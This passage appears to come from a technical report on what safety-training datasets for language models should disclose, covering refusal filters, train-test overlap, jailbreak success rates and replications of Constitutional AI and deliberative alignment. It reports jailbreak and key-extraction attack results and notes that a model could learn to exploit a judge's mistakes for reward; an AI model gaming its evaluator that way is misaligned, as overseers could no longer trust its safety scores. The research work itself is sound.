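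### An entry for XGuard-Train

Without a clean estimate of what turn structure does, a developer should record all five parts. For the 14,000-conversation run, the entry would be:

| To record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number of turns | 5.10 on average in the full dataset |
| Where the harmful aim appears | Later turns, after a neutral opening |
| Earlier replies | From the attacked models; some may be partly harmful |
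| Replies the model learned to reproduce | Not stated |
| System prompt during training | None mentioned |
| Harmless conversations of the same shape | None mentioned |

Anyone with the files can fill in the first three rows, but only the developers can fill in the fourth. The entry in the fifth row can differ even between models in the same paper. Li and colleagues trained their three smaller models with a system prompt telling them always to carry out users' instructions, and their two larger models without one.

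Reports of multi-turn results also need to state the test's turn limit. When Rahman and colleagues attacked a model trained on SafeMTData, the attack success rate (ASR) was 19.5% with two turns and 92.7% with eight. Extra turns don't always have this effect. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn tests of harmful tasks for AI agents. Refusal rates differed by about 6 percentage points on average, and four of the eight models refused more often in the multi-turn version. The two tests also differed in their prompts and tools, so the comparison is rough.

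The rule for counting a failure can matter as much as the turn limit. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if any reply in the conversation is harmful. Hu and colleagues score the safety of each reply from −3 to 3 and require an average of at least 2.8. A conversation with nine replies that score 3 and one that scores 1 averages exactly 2.8, so it passes. In a separate analysis of when models first fail, they count any score below 2 as a failure, so the same conversation would fail.

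## What was filtered out, and overlap with test prompts

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. They remove duplicates, poor responses and prompts that appear in tests, and the released files contain only what is left.

The clearest evidence that this can change a safety result comes from Tulu2Mix, the collection of general instructions used in the WildJailbreak experiments. Before adding any safety data, the researchers deleted every example whose response contained a stock refusal phrase. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* compares Llama 2 7B after training on the original collection and on the filtered one:

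| Test | Original Tulu2Mix | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ASR | 20.8% | 59.1% |
| ToxiGen, toxic statements about groups of people | 3.3% | 65.9% |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks, ASR | 49.7% | 66.0% |
| XSTest, harmful prompts refused | 83.0% | 79.5% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 9.6% | 8.4% |

The filter nearly tripled the attack success rate on HarmBench and made toxic statements 20 times as common. But the model refused only seven fewer of XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, so a team that relied on XSTest would have thought the filter almost harmless.

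The researchers filtered Tulu2Mix because some responses refused and then complied, along the lines of "I apologize, but I can't encourage harming a dog. That said, here are three ways to do it." They thought a model couldn't learn coherent refusals from such examples. The filter used a list of phrases that also appear in sound refusals, so it removed both. One of the phrases, "As an AI language model, I don't have personal", would also catch a harmless reply about having no personal taste in music. The team didn't train a model with only the contradictory responses removed, so it is unclear how much harm those responses did.

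The filter also affects how large the benefit of WildJailbreak appears. Adding that dataset to the filtered collection gave an ASR of 3.1% on HarmBench, which is 56 points lower than the filtered collection alone but only 17.7 points lower than the original Tulu2Mix. The paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of 85.1%, uses the original, which is the more demanding comparison. Another team could truthfully report the 56-point reduction instead, which would make its dataset look about three times as effective.

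The filtered collection has about 300,000 examples. The paper doesn't give the count before filtering, so readers can't tell how many deletions led to the 38-point rise in ASR.

### Five common filters

A typical pipeline has five stages. The examples in this table are invented:

| Stage | What it might remove | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | The question about killing fleas on a dog, because it shares most of its words with the one about killing the dog | Harmful prompts lose their look-alikes |
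| Harm classifier | A question about dangerous doses of slug bait, because it seems mild | The definition of harm becomes narrower |
| Refusal-keyword filter | Any response with "I apologize, but" | The model sees fewer refusals |
| Quality or agreement filter | A question about swear words, because the labellers disagreed | Borderline requests disappear |
| Removal of test prompts | The question about killing the dog, because a public test contains it | The model sees fewer well-known harmful requests |

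The order of the filtering stages can also affect which requests remain in the dataset. Suppose two copies of a harmful request have different responses, one with the phrase "I apologize, but" and one without it. If deduplication runs first and keeps the copy with the phrase, the keyword filter then deletes that copy, and the request disappears from the dataset. If the keyword filter runs first, the copy without the phrase survives.

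WildJailbreak's pipeline shows how much judgement a harm classifier can involve. The researchers found systematic errors in existing classifiers, so they trained their own on 8,786 harmful and 7,486 benign prompts. They kept a training label only if GPT-4 gave the same verdict under four different sets of instructions. The classifier agreed with human labels on 90% of plain prompts and 81% of adversarial ones. A mistake can either discard a useful harmful prompt or keep a harmless one and pair it with a refusal, which teaches over-refusal. The accuracy figures don't show which mistake was more common.

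Even a filter unrelated to safety can remove refusals. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe a later and larger training collection from the same institute. They dropped examples containing certain keywords, such as "OpenAI", apparently so that the model wouldn't misidentify its maker. That filter would also remove a refusal that begins "As an AI developed by OpenAI".

### Cleaning the Helpful and Harmless data

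Agreement filters decide which disagreements a model gets to see. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, cleaned Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF data. They ignored the workers' original choices and asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better. They then sorted the pairs into six categories:

| Category | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same | GPT-4 chose the workers' preferred response at least three times | Kept |
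| Opposite | GPT-4 chose the other response at least three times | Kept |
| Vague | GPT-4 chose each response twice | Discarded |
| Toxic | The preferred response was toxic | Discarded |
| Repetitive | The two responses were identical | Discarded |
| Empty | One response was empty | Discarded |

(The paper's printed definition of "opposite" repeats that of "same", evidently by mistake.)

Removing identical and empty responses is uncontroversial because a model learns nothing from them. The other rules change what the dataset represents. Discarding toxic preferred responses removes pairs in which the preferred answer was only the less bad of the two, and Chehbouni and colleagues' audit suggests such pairs may be common. Removing vague pairs leaves the clearer cases. The "opposite" pairs stay in the dataset but follow GPT-4's preference, so a dataset known for human preferences reflects a model's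 preferences where the two disagree.

Liu and colleagues then tested existing reward models on the cleaned test sets, counting how often each gave the better response a higher score. On the harmlessness set, accuracy ranged from 45% for a model based on GPT-J to 77% for Starling-34B, where guessing would give 50%. Beaver-7B reached 62% on harmlessness but only 25% on one of the helpfulness sets. These results are a good reason to check a reward model before using it to rank training data, but they don't show that training on the cleaned data produces a better reward model. Because GPT-4 labelled the test sets, they also favour models that rank responses the way GPT-4 does.

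### Keeping only the safest text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing harmful text from the web data a model first learns language from makes the model safer. They scored each text from 0 (safest) to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of this text, gave each model the same kind of safety training, and fine-tuned it on school maths problems.

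| Text used in pretraining | ASR after the maths training |
|---|---|
| All of it, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0, plus rewritten versions of texts with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on texts with scores of 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten texts presented sensitive subjects in an educational way. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. This is plausible, but the five-point rise from filtering alone is weak evidence for it, since a different random seed can change a result by as much. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is much harder to attribute to chance, and it supports rewriting harmful text over deleting it, at least in pretraining.

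The timing of the test matters too. Right after safety training, all the models Maini and colleagues compared had an ASR near zero, so a team that tested only then would have reported that the choice of pretraining text made no difference.

### Tracing damage to individual examples

A filter could also look for an example's effect instead of harmful content. In *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues did this for the 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 collection by computing each example's gradient, which determines how training on it would change a model's weights. They also computed gradients for 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF.

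Let *g*(*z*) be the gradient for a training example *z* and *g*(*u*) the gradient for an unsafe response *u*. One small training step on *z*, with learning rate η, changes the loss on *u* by about

−η *g*(*z*) · *g*(*u*)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, the loss falls, and the unsafe response becomes more probable. To save computing time, the team used a small Qwen model, only its last four layers, and compressed gradients. They removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe responses and trained four other models on the rest. These are the ASRs under the GCG attack, averaged over three training runs:

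| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by an LLM judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and refers to Qwen, whose ASR fell by 10.7 points. The gradient filter also gave the lowest ASR under a multi-turn attack, three to seven points lower than using all the data. Over-refusal changed by less than four points in either direction, so the safety gains didn't come just from refusing more.

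Random removal is a fair comparison here, and the gradient filter clearly beat it in the three smaller models. The comparison with the LLM judge is less fair than it looks. The judge scored every example from 0 to 5, and the team removed the worst-scoring 20%. In seven subsets, covering subjects as different as school maths, coding and scientific papers, this removed almost the same share, 15.4% to 15.7%. Reddy and colleagues think this happened because the judge sees only surface content. A simpler explanation is that most examples tied for the best score, so the quota was filled with arbitrary picks among them. If a share *f* of the data scored worse than that, the figures imply

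(0.20 − *f*)/(1 − *f*) ≈ 0.155, so *f* ≈ 0.05

On this account, the judge flagged about 5% of the data, and nearly three-quarters of the removed data was close to a random sample. A score cutoff would have tested the judge better than the fixed quota did.

Both filters also removed a lot of safety training data. The gradient filter removed 39% of the examples from WildJailbreak and 41% of those from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset. The judge removed 33% and 44%, respectively. The two sources' combined share of the collection fell from 10.6% to about 8% under either filter. The gradient filter removed one example that was a single-sentence refusal and kept another that declined to help with dogfighting but offered help with legal activities involving dogs. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but the removal of a refusal shows why "we filtered out unsafe data" is a poor description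 of what happened.

### How test prompts reach training data

Removing test prompts is the only filter whose absence can make a result look better than it is. Train-test overlap, where test prompts or close variants appear in the training data, often arises unintentionally. For example, people post a jailbreak template online, and others try it on a chatbot. One team collects the template for a test, while another collects the chatbot's logs, which contain the template, for training.

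Lambert and colleagues searched public training sets for prompts from the tests they planned to use. They found these shares of test prompts with a match:

| Training set | "Do Anything Now" | JailbreakTrigger | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Training examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, GPT-4 conversations | 54.0% | 9.0% | Not listed | Not listed | 5.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 39.7% | 19.0% | Not listed | Not listed | 1.1% |
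| WildJailbreak | Not listed | Not listed | 6.3% | 8.2% | 0.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 90.3% | 75.0% | 9.4% | Not listed | Left out entirely |

The paper lists only overlaps above 5%. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are logs of real chatbot conversations, and Lambert and colleagues warn that such data is likely to overlap with existing tests.

As the last column shows, a team should state the denominator of any overlap percentage it reports. The researchers removed only 1.1% of WildGuardMix, but before the removal the dataset matched 39.7% of the prompts in one test.

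Tests also overlap with each other. The "Do Anything Now" test combines jailbreak templates with requests from HarmBench, and WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful test is also built from HarmBench requests. These two tests and HarmBench itself are three of the six in Tülu 3's safety average, so one HarmBench request copied into the training data could affect all three.

### What a matching rule can miss

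The simplest check is whether the training data contains exact copies of test prompts. *HARC* (2026), a study of a safety training method, reports that its SafeRLHF training data overlaps with its attack tests in topic "but not in exact prompt". This rules out exact copies, but the training data could still contain slightly reworded test prompts.

Lambert and colleagues used a looser rule based on 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive tokens. A token in a test prompt counts as matched if it belongs to an 8-gram that also appears in a training prompt. If one training prompt matches more than half of a test prompt's tokens, the two prompts count as overlapping. A training set counts as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the prompts in any test. They dropped each contaminated set entirely or, if that would hurt the model's performance, removed only the matching examples.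 They compared only prompts, because developers often generate new responses for old prompts.

Suppose a test contains "How do I kill my neighbour's dog without anyone finding out?" Treating each of its 11 words as a token gives these results for three invented training prompts:

| Training prompt | Longest shared run | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill my neighbour's dog without getting caught?" | 8 words | Yes, 8 of 11 words match |
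| "How do I kill my neighbour's cat without anyone finding out?" | 6 words | No |
| "What's the quietest way to get rid of next door's dog?" | None | No |

An exact-match check would miss all three. The 8-gram rule catches the first but misses the second, where only one word differs. Lambert and colleagues found that their rule could catch maths problems with only the numbers changed, but those problems are usually longer. Many safety prompts are short, and one with fewer than eight tokens can never match. The rule can also produce false positives. If a long jailbreak template makes up more than half of a test prompt, the rule reports an overlap even when the harmful request inside is new.

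Similarity checks based on embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, can in principle catch paraphrases. Lambert and colleagues tried this but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different prompt on the same subject. Deliberate evasion is even harder to catch. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) reports that training on rephrased test questions escaped detection and raised scores on public benchmarks by up to 15%.

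WildJailbreak contains imitations of XSTest prompts, such as "How can I hack my way through a jungle?" The 8-gram rule didn't flag this resemblance, and XSTest isn't among the tests that Lambert and colleagues list as overlapping with the dataset. WildJailbreak's creators state that the HarmBench requests behind their own test don't overlap with their harmful training prompts, while Lambert and colleagues found matches for 6.3% of HarmBench. Both can be right, because the two teams used different parts of HarmBench and may have defined overlap differently.

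### How far could overlap lower an ASR?

A simple calculation limits the damage from matched prompts. Let *o* be the share of test prompts with a match, *d* the ASR on those prompts and *c* the ASR on the rest. The reported rate *a* is then

*a* = *od* + (1 − *o*)*c*

In the worst case, the model has memorised a refusal for every matched prompt, so *d* = 0 and *c* = *a*/(1 − *o*). For WildJailbreak's 3.1% on HarmBench, an overlap of 6.3% would then mean a true rate of at most 3.3% on new prompts. About 20 prompts matched in the version of HarmBench that Lambert and colleagues used. Even if all 20 were among the 159 that WildTeaming tested, the rate would rise only to about 3.5%, so memorised test prompts can't explain the 3.1% result.

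Overlap could distort results on the "Do Anything Now" test much more. If a model had trained on the unfiltered WildChat data, which matches 54% of the test prompts, a reported ASR of 14% could mean a rate of 30% on the unmatched prompts. At 90.3% overlap, even a reported ASR of 5% could mean a rate above 50% on those prompts. The calculation counts only the matches that a rule finds, so paraphrases could make the true effect larger.

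None of the studies discussed here directly measures this inflation by scoring a safety-trained model separately on matched and unmatched prompts. The nearest case is the WildTeaming model trained on older public safety data. Its ASR fell by 39 points on "Do Anything Now" attacks, which its training data included, but by less than four points on two other adversarial tests. But the model may have learned to recognise the templates without memorising any test prompt. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern when training on scenarios like their fictional dilemmas improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

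Lambert and colleagues saw small drops in performance after several rounds of removing test prompts from the training data. They don't show how much of the drop came from losing an unfair advantage and how much from losing useful training data, and the drops are for the whole collection.

Their other safety result shows that the data remains useful after removing the test prompts. At the SFT stage, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 93.1 on the six safety tests (higher is better), compared with 74.7 without the safety datasets. Most other skills stayed about the same. Copied prompts are unlikely to account for much of the 18-point gain, because the team had already removed the matches.

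A subtler advantage remains because two of the six tests come from the makers of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix and closely resemble those training sets. The team set aside other tests that it didn't look at during development, but none of them measured safety. Every safety score in the paper therefore comes from tests that the researchers could consult while choosing their data, and no matching rule can detect whether that influenced their choices.

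### Recording filters and overlap

The keyword filter on Tulu2Mix changed the ASR by 38 points, so by the disclosure rule almost any safety claim needs to mention a filter that removes refusals. The gradient filter's effect of 5 to 11 points is large enough to matter for many claims too. Here is what the two best-documented cases would look like in a record:

| To record | Tulu2Mix refusal filter | Tülu 3's removal of test prompts from WildJailbreak |
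|---|---|---|
| Text checked | Responses | Prompts |
| Rule and version | A list of phrases, three of them given as examples | 8-gram matching, with public code |
| Threshold | Any listed phrase | More than half of a test prompt's tokens |
| Examples before | Not stated | About 262,000 |
| Examples after | About 300,000 | About 260,000, later cut to 50,000 |
| Test overlap before removal | Not stated | HarmBench 6.3%, WildGuardTest 8.2% |

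If a classifier filters the data, the record should include the model's version and full instructions. If the filter removes a fixed share of the data, the record should also give the cutoff score and the method for breaking ties. Counts for each type of example matter more than a total, because a filter that removes 20% of a collection can remove 40% of its safety data.

The overlap entry should cover every test behind the claim, including those with no matches, and name any test that shares its source prompts or its generation process with the training data. A team that finds matches after training can use the answers it already has to report the attack success rate with and without the matched prompts, so it doesn't have to start again.

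## Which omissions block replication

Few papers record every property covered so far. How much an omission hinders replication depends on how often papers leave the detail out, how far it can change a result, and whether an outsider can work it out. An outsider with the training files can count the turns in a conversation but can't tell whether the team deleted refusals. Deleting them raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 38 points with Tulu2Mix.

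One way to find the omissions that block replication is to follow a published description and note where it lacks a necessary detail. Several researchers have tried this with well-known safety methods.

### Constitutional AI in a smaller model

In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trains on the rewrites. In a second stage, a language model picks the less harmful of two new answers, and these choices replace human labels. With *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic released the principles, a set of example prompts and some of the model's responses.

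Xue Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages with Llama 3-8B. Zhang took the principles and the harmful questions from Anthropic's public files, but other parts changed:

| Part | Anthropic's version | Zhang's version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | About 52 billion parameters | 8 billion |
| Training before the first stage | Reinforcement learning for helpfulness | SFT on Alpaca-GPT4, a public instruction set |
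| Second stage | A reward model and reinforcement learning | DPO on 5,000 preference pairs |
| Who picked the better answer | An Anthropic language model | GPT-4o |

Zhang made some of these changes by choice, not to fill a gap in the description. Zhang used a small model to find out whether the method works in one, and chose DPO because it takes less effort. But an outsider could not have kept the first two rows the same, because Anthropic has not released the original model.

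The method made Llama safer, reducing its attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI from 71% to 42%, a relative drop of 40.8%. The abstract reports this drop as an MT-Bench result, but MT-Bench tests conversation rather than safety. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, and most of that loss came in the second turn of each conversation.

After training, the model also began to end some answers by repeating "Have a great day! :)" over and over. Zhang traced this to the rewritten answers, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis, and concluded that small models may be unable to improve themselves in this way. Uncleaned data is a simpler explanation. Zhang recommends cleaning the rewrites but leaves testing this to future work, so nobody knows whether cleaning would have prevented the fault. Reporting a cleaning step takes one sentence, and omitting it could lead the next team to waste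 a training run.

Zhang compared the trained model only with its own starting point, so the paper doesn't show how far the result fell short of Anthropic's. Zhang also doesn't name the judge used to measure the two attack success rates (ASRs), so another team would have to guess it before repeating the measurement.

A second study, *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), tested the critique and rewriting steps on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 90 prompts from HarmBench. It first suppressed the models' existing refusals to isolate the method's contribution. Anthropic's model, Zhang's model and these four therefore began with different amounts of earlier training, and a reader who sees only the name "Constitutional AI" can't tell how much of the final safety was present before the method was applied.

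### Deliberative alignment from open parts

According to OpenAI's description of *deliberative alignment*, the company first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. To make the safety data, it has the model answer with the relevant policy in its prompt, then deletes the policy, much as it does for safe completions. Training on this data teaches the model to recall the policy by itself.

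An outsider can follow these steps, but not with OpenAI's starting model or prompts. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used open substitutes. They took prompts from STAR-41K, a public dataset, and had seven open reasoning models write the responses. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and trained six chat models on the rest.

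These substitutions changed the kind of data as well as its source. OpenAI's model learns from its own responses, while the six chat models learned from responses written by another model, the teacher. A given student became much safer with some teachers than with others, and neither the teacher's size nor its own safety reliably predicted the result. Weak teachers also damaged general ability. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, lost 48% to 57% of its score on maths and general knowledge after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

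Pathmanathan and Huang note that an earlier open version, by Shi and colleagues, found that the problem grew with the difference in size between teacher and student. The two attempts to repeat the method disagree about a basic ingredient, but they used different models and different amounts of data, so it is unclear which change explains the disagreement.

Some failures seem to come from the student model rather than the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang used cosine similarity to compare the student's internal activity before and after training, measured at the last token of a prompt and its answer. The similarity tended to be higher for unsafe answers, which means that the trained model was still processing them much as it had before. To pick the safest of eight answers, they kept the one with the lowest similarity. This cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% in relative terms on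 three tests, while picking at random changed it by less than 3%. If unsafe habits survive training in this way, a team that copied OpenAI's data exactly but started with a different model would still see different failures.

The scores are also hard to compare with anyone else's because Llama Guard filtered the training data, supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, and scored the finished models. A student model that learned to exploit one of Llama Guard's mistakes would be rewarded for it in training and score well for it in the test.

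Other teams have filled the gaps differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists SafeChain and STAR-1 as datasets built with a similar strategy, along with a project that generated its reasoning from regulatory standards. So "trained with deliberative alignment" can refer to data written under different rules about what is harmful.

### Failures and corrections in Portuguese

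Menezes and colleagues based their Portuguese model on AnswerCarefully, a Japanese project's method of fine-tuning on a dedicated set of safety examples. They also report that three attempts at DPO, two of them on an earlier version of the model, failed to stop it from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training software's measure of how well the model separated better responses from worse ones reached a perfect 1.0, but the answers the model wrote didn't change, so a team that saw only the training curves would have thought the method had worked.

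The project's records show how easily a small documentation error can change what readers conclude. An early version of its public files listed a dataset that the team had considered but not used. That dataset shares sources with three of the project's tests, so the entry implied that the model had trained on test material. The team corrected the error before publication. If the files had instead omitted a dataset that the team had used, the error would have been harder to notice.

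The entries in the main table of sources add up to about 499,000 examples, but only about 294,000 remained after deduplication and filtering. The table doesn't show which sources lost the most, but the team put the final counts in its public repository.

The released model files also lack a setting for the conversation template, so standard software may format prompts in a way that the model never saw in training. Menezes and colleagues tested the effect of wrong templates on four questions. The average probability that the model assigned to its own words fell from 0.66 with the right template to 0.35 with three wrong ones, and its answers went off topic. They ran this test before safety training, so the effect on refusals is unknown. The model's documentation gives the exact template, but someone who missed it could easily conclude that the published safety results were false.

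### How often papers leave details out

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) provides some figures from a neighbouring field. It covers all 72 papers centred on language models that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, which are mistakes or omissions that can undermine a result. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

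Five of the nine bear on safety training data:

| Pitfall | Papers affected, of 72 | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear model version | 62 | 0 |
| Data leakage, including test data in training | 47 | 10 |
| Conclusions about models that the researchers did not test | 34 | 5 |
| Labels written by a model, without a check | 15 | 9 |
| Training on text written by other models | 10 | 0 |

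The middle column includes papers with a partial or probable problem. The version was unclear throughout 53 papers (73.6%) and in part of another nine. Data leakage affected 47 papers (65.2%), although a later passage gives 57% without explaining the difference. More than half of these leakage cases are only probable, usually because the test was online before the model's training cutoff. The leakage cases concern pretraining data more than any safety dataset.

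Most of the 72 papers are unrelated to refusal training. Many use language models to find or repair flaws in software, and only 14 fall under generative AI safety, the closest category. The 73.6% is therefore a poor estimate for papers on safety data, but it does show that good conferences often accept papers that don't name the model version.

Evertz and colleagues also tested how much the version matters. They rebuilt a published detector of hateful posts whose creators had written only that it used "GPT-4". Three versions were available, so they tried each:

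| Version | Share of hateful posts found | Share of flagged posts that were hateful |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 82% | 87% |
| January 2024 preview | 41% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 62% | 88% |

A team that used GPT-4 to filter hateful text out of its training data could therefore remove 41% or 82% of that text, depending on the version, and describe the filter in the same words either way. The version also affects how often attacks succeed. In a game where the attacker tries to make a model reveal a secret key, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%.

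Even when a model is public, its name may not be enough to replicate a result. Many people run compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. One supplier's 4-bit copy of CodeLlama 7B revealed the key in 58% of attempts, compared with 19% for its uncompressed copy. Another supplier's 4-bit copy revealed it in 15%. A record should therefore include the exact file as well as the number of bits.

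Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by adding 20% of the test examples to the training data of models that look for software flaws. The F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives a rough idea of how much undisclosed overlap between training and test data can raise scores, although the experiment wasn't a safety test.

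### What companies disclose

Companies disclose less than published papers do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model. The average score was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. On the five questions about the size, content and availability of the training data, the average was 15%, and eight companies scored zero.

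These are the results that matter most for comparing safety claims:

| What the company had to disclose | Companies that did, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Main sources of synthetic data | At least 2 and at most 10 |
| Training data in enough detail for an outsider to replicate it | IBM, and possibly Writer |
| Measured effect of its safety mitigations | 3 (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) |
| Code and prompts for repeating that measurement | 0 |
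| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |

Wan and colleagues don't give separate counts for the first two rows, but some companies' answers can be inferred from their category scores. IBM answered every question about acquiring data, and AI21 Labs missed only the one about licensed sources, so both must have named their synthetic sources. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero in the category.

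A company could get a perfect score and still leave out information needed to compare safety claims. The questions cover a model's training data as a whole, so a company could name its main synthetic sources without mentioning the small share that teaches refusals. The overlap question covers tests of ability, not safety, though a company that doesn't report overlap with ability tests seems unlikely to report overlap with safety tests.

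Some of the opacity comes from how the reports were prepared. Seven companies filled in their own, and the Index team prepared the other six from public sources. The team's reports scored about half as high, partly because some of the answers had never been published. According to the Index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

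The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but 55 of the 100 questions were new and others had become stricter, so the fall exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Some companies did stop disclosing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, but a year later it gave no figure for its newer model.

Companies give two main reasons for withholding information. Anthropic answers 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information is proprietary. Google argues that details about training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful text where the company will collect it. Wan and colleagues reply that companies facing similar pressures disclose very different amounts, so much of the secrecy must be a choice.

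IBM's score of 95 only partly supports that reply. IBM sells to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask what a model was trained on, and it spent about $10 million on the model in question. A company with a far more expensive model has more to lose by describing it. But competition and security are weak reasons to withhold the details that matter here, because a count of refusals or the name of a judge would give a rival very little and an attacker almost nothing. Developers do have good reasons to keep the full list of harmful prompts private.

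### Model cards for open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but it may be no better documented than a closed one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Of these, 498 had a model card, a page describing the model, and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields.

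That second figure is less reassuring than it looks because the study measured safety content largely by searching for keywords, which can't distinguish a test result from a warning that the model "may generate harmful content". Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain such warnings without describing any test or the conditions under which the model fails. They also found that cards rarely disclose, in any standard form, when another model wrote the training data or ranked the responses. They give no count for either problem.

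The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered, while the developer's identity explained much more. User pressure alone therefore seems unlikely to fix these omissions.

Most models on the site are versions that other people have fine-tuned, often without access to the original safety data. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, searched for fine-tuned versions of four small models and found about 2,700. A keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300, and a language model then checked whether each description covered the task, the training method, the dataset and safety. The check was lenient, because a description could pass on the dataset by naming it, without giving the number of examples, the generator model or any filters.

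The two researchers then tested a small selection of the models. Seven versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct ranged from 6 points safer than the original to 14 points less safe, so users can infer little about a version's safety from the name of the model it was built on. Because the selection came mostly from the better-documented models, the study can't show whether poorly documented versions are less safe.

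### What conferences and laws require

Conferences could demand more, and they already ask for much of what is missing. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, includes the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The conference asks authors to explain how to get the raw, preprocessed, intermediate and generated data, but it accepts "No" as an answer. Reviewers also can't reject a paper just for withholding its code unless the code is central to the contribution. Letting authors withhold dangerous data is reasonable, but they can also withhold details that would be safe to publish.

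The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. According to Wan and colleagues, it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, following an official template. The requirement took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026, and applies even to developers that haven't signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Wan and colleagues expect it to make companies more open, and they matched their own questions to the template's categories. Those questions mostly sort data by how a company acquired it, such as by crawling the web, buying a licence or generating text with a model. A summary organised the same way could mention synthetic data without stating how much of it was used to train the model to refuse, or whose definition of harm was applied.

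Rules about disclosing safety risks apply more narrowly. Chae and colleagues point out that the relevant duties mainly cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations under the AI Act and more than 10²⁶ under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. An 8-billion-parameter model that a university lab fine-tunes on 2,000 safety examples is far below both thresholds, and so are most of the models in published experiments on safety data.

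### Ranking the omissions

The order in the table below is an editorial judgment. It assumes that a team has released its training files, and it gives the most weight to whether an outsider can recover the missing detail from them, followed by the size of the effect. Frequency counts least because the available figures come from security papers and large companies, not from papers on safety data. If the files are private, an outsider can recover almost nothing, so the harmless examples move to the top because they have the largest effect.

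| Rank | Omission | How often it occurs | How far it can move a result | Can an outsider recover it from the files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filters, above all those that remove refusals | No count | 38 points of ASR | No |
| 2 | Instructions given to the generator model | No count; cards rarely disclose another model's influence | 31 points of ASR | No, if the team deleted them |
| 3 | Exact version of the generator, filter or judge | At least partly unclear in 62 of 72 security papers | 8 to 14 points of ASR for the generator | Rarely |
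| 4 | Source, number and weighting of harmless examples | No count | 53 to 61 points of over-refusal | The number, yes; the weighting, no |
| 5 | Starting model and its earlier training | Usually named, but often unavailable | ASR from 14% to 43% with the same 10% of safety data | Only if its developer has released it |
| 6 | Written definition of harm | No count | About 10 points | Partly, from borderline examples |
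| 7 | Which replies in a conversation the model learned to reproduce | No count | No clean estimate | No |
| 8 | Overlap with test prompts | No adequate disclosure from 13 companies for capability tests | Not measured for safety | Yes, apart from paraphrases |
| 9 | Type of safe response | No count | 17 to 38 points of over-refusal | Yes, by reading a sample |
| 10 | Number of turns | No count | No clean estimate | Yes, by counting |

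## Writing the disclosure and comparing two claims

A team could avoid every omission in that ranking by filling in one page. The page should describe one training run and the result the team claims for it, because the same dataset can give different results in different training mixes. A team comparing two runs fills in two pages.

### A one-page record

The entries below are invented.

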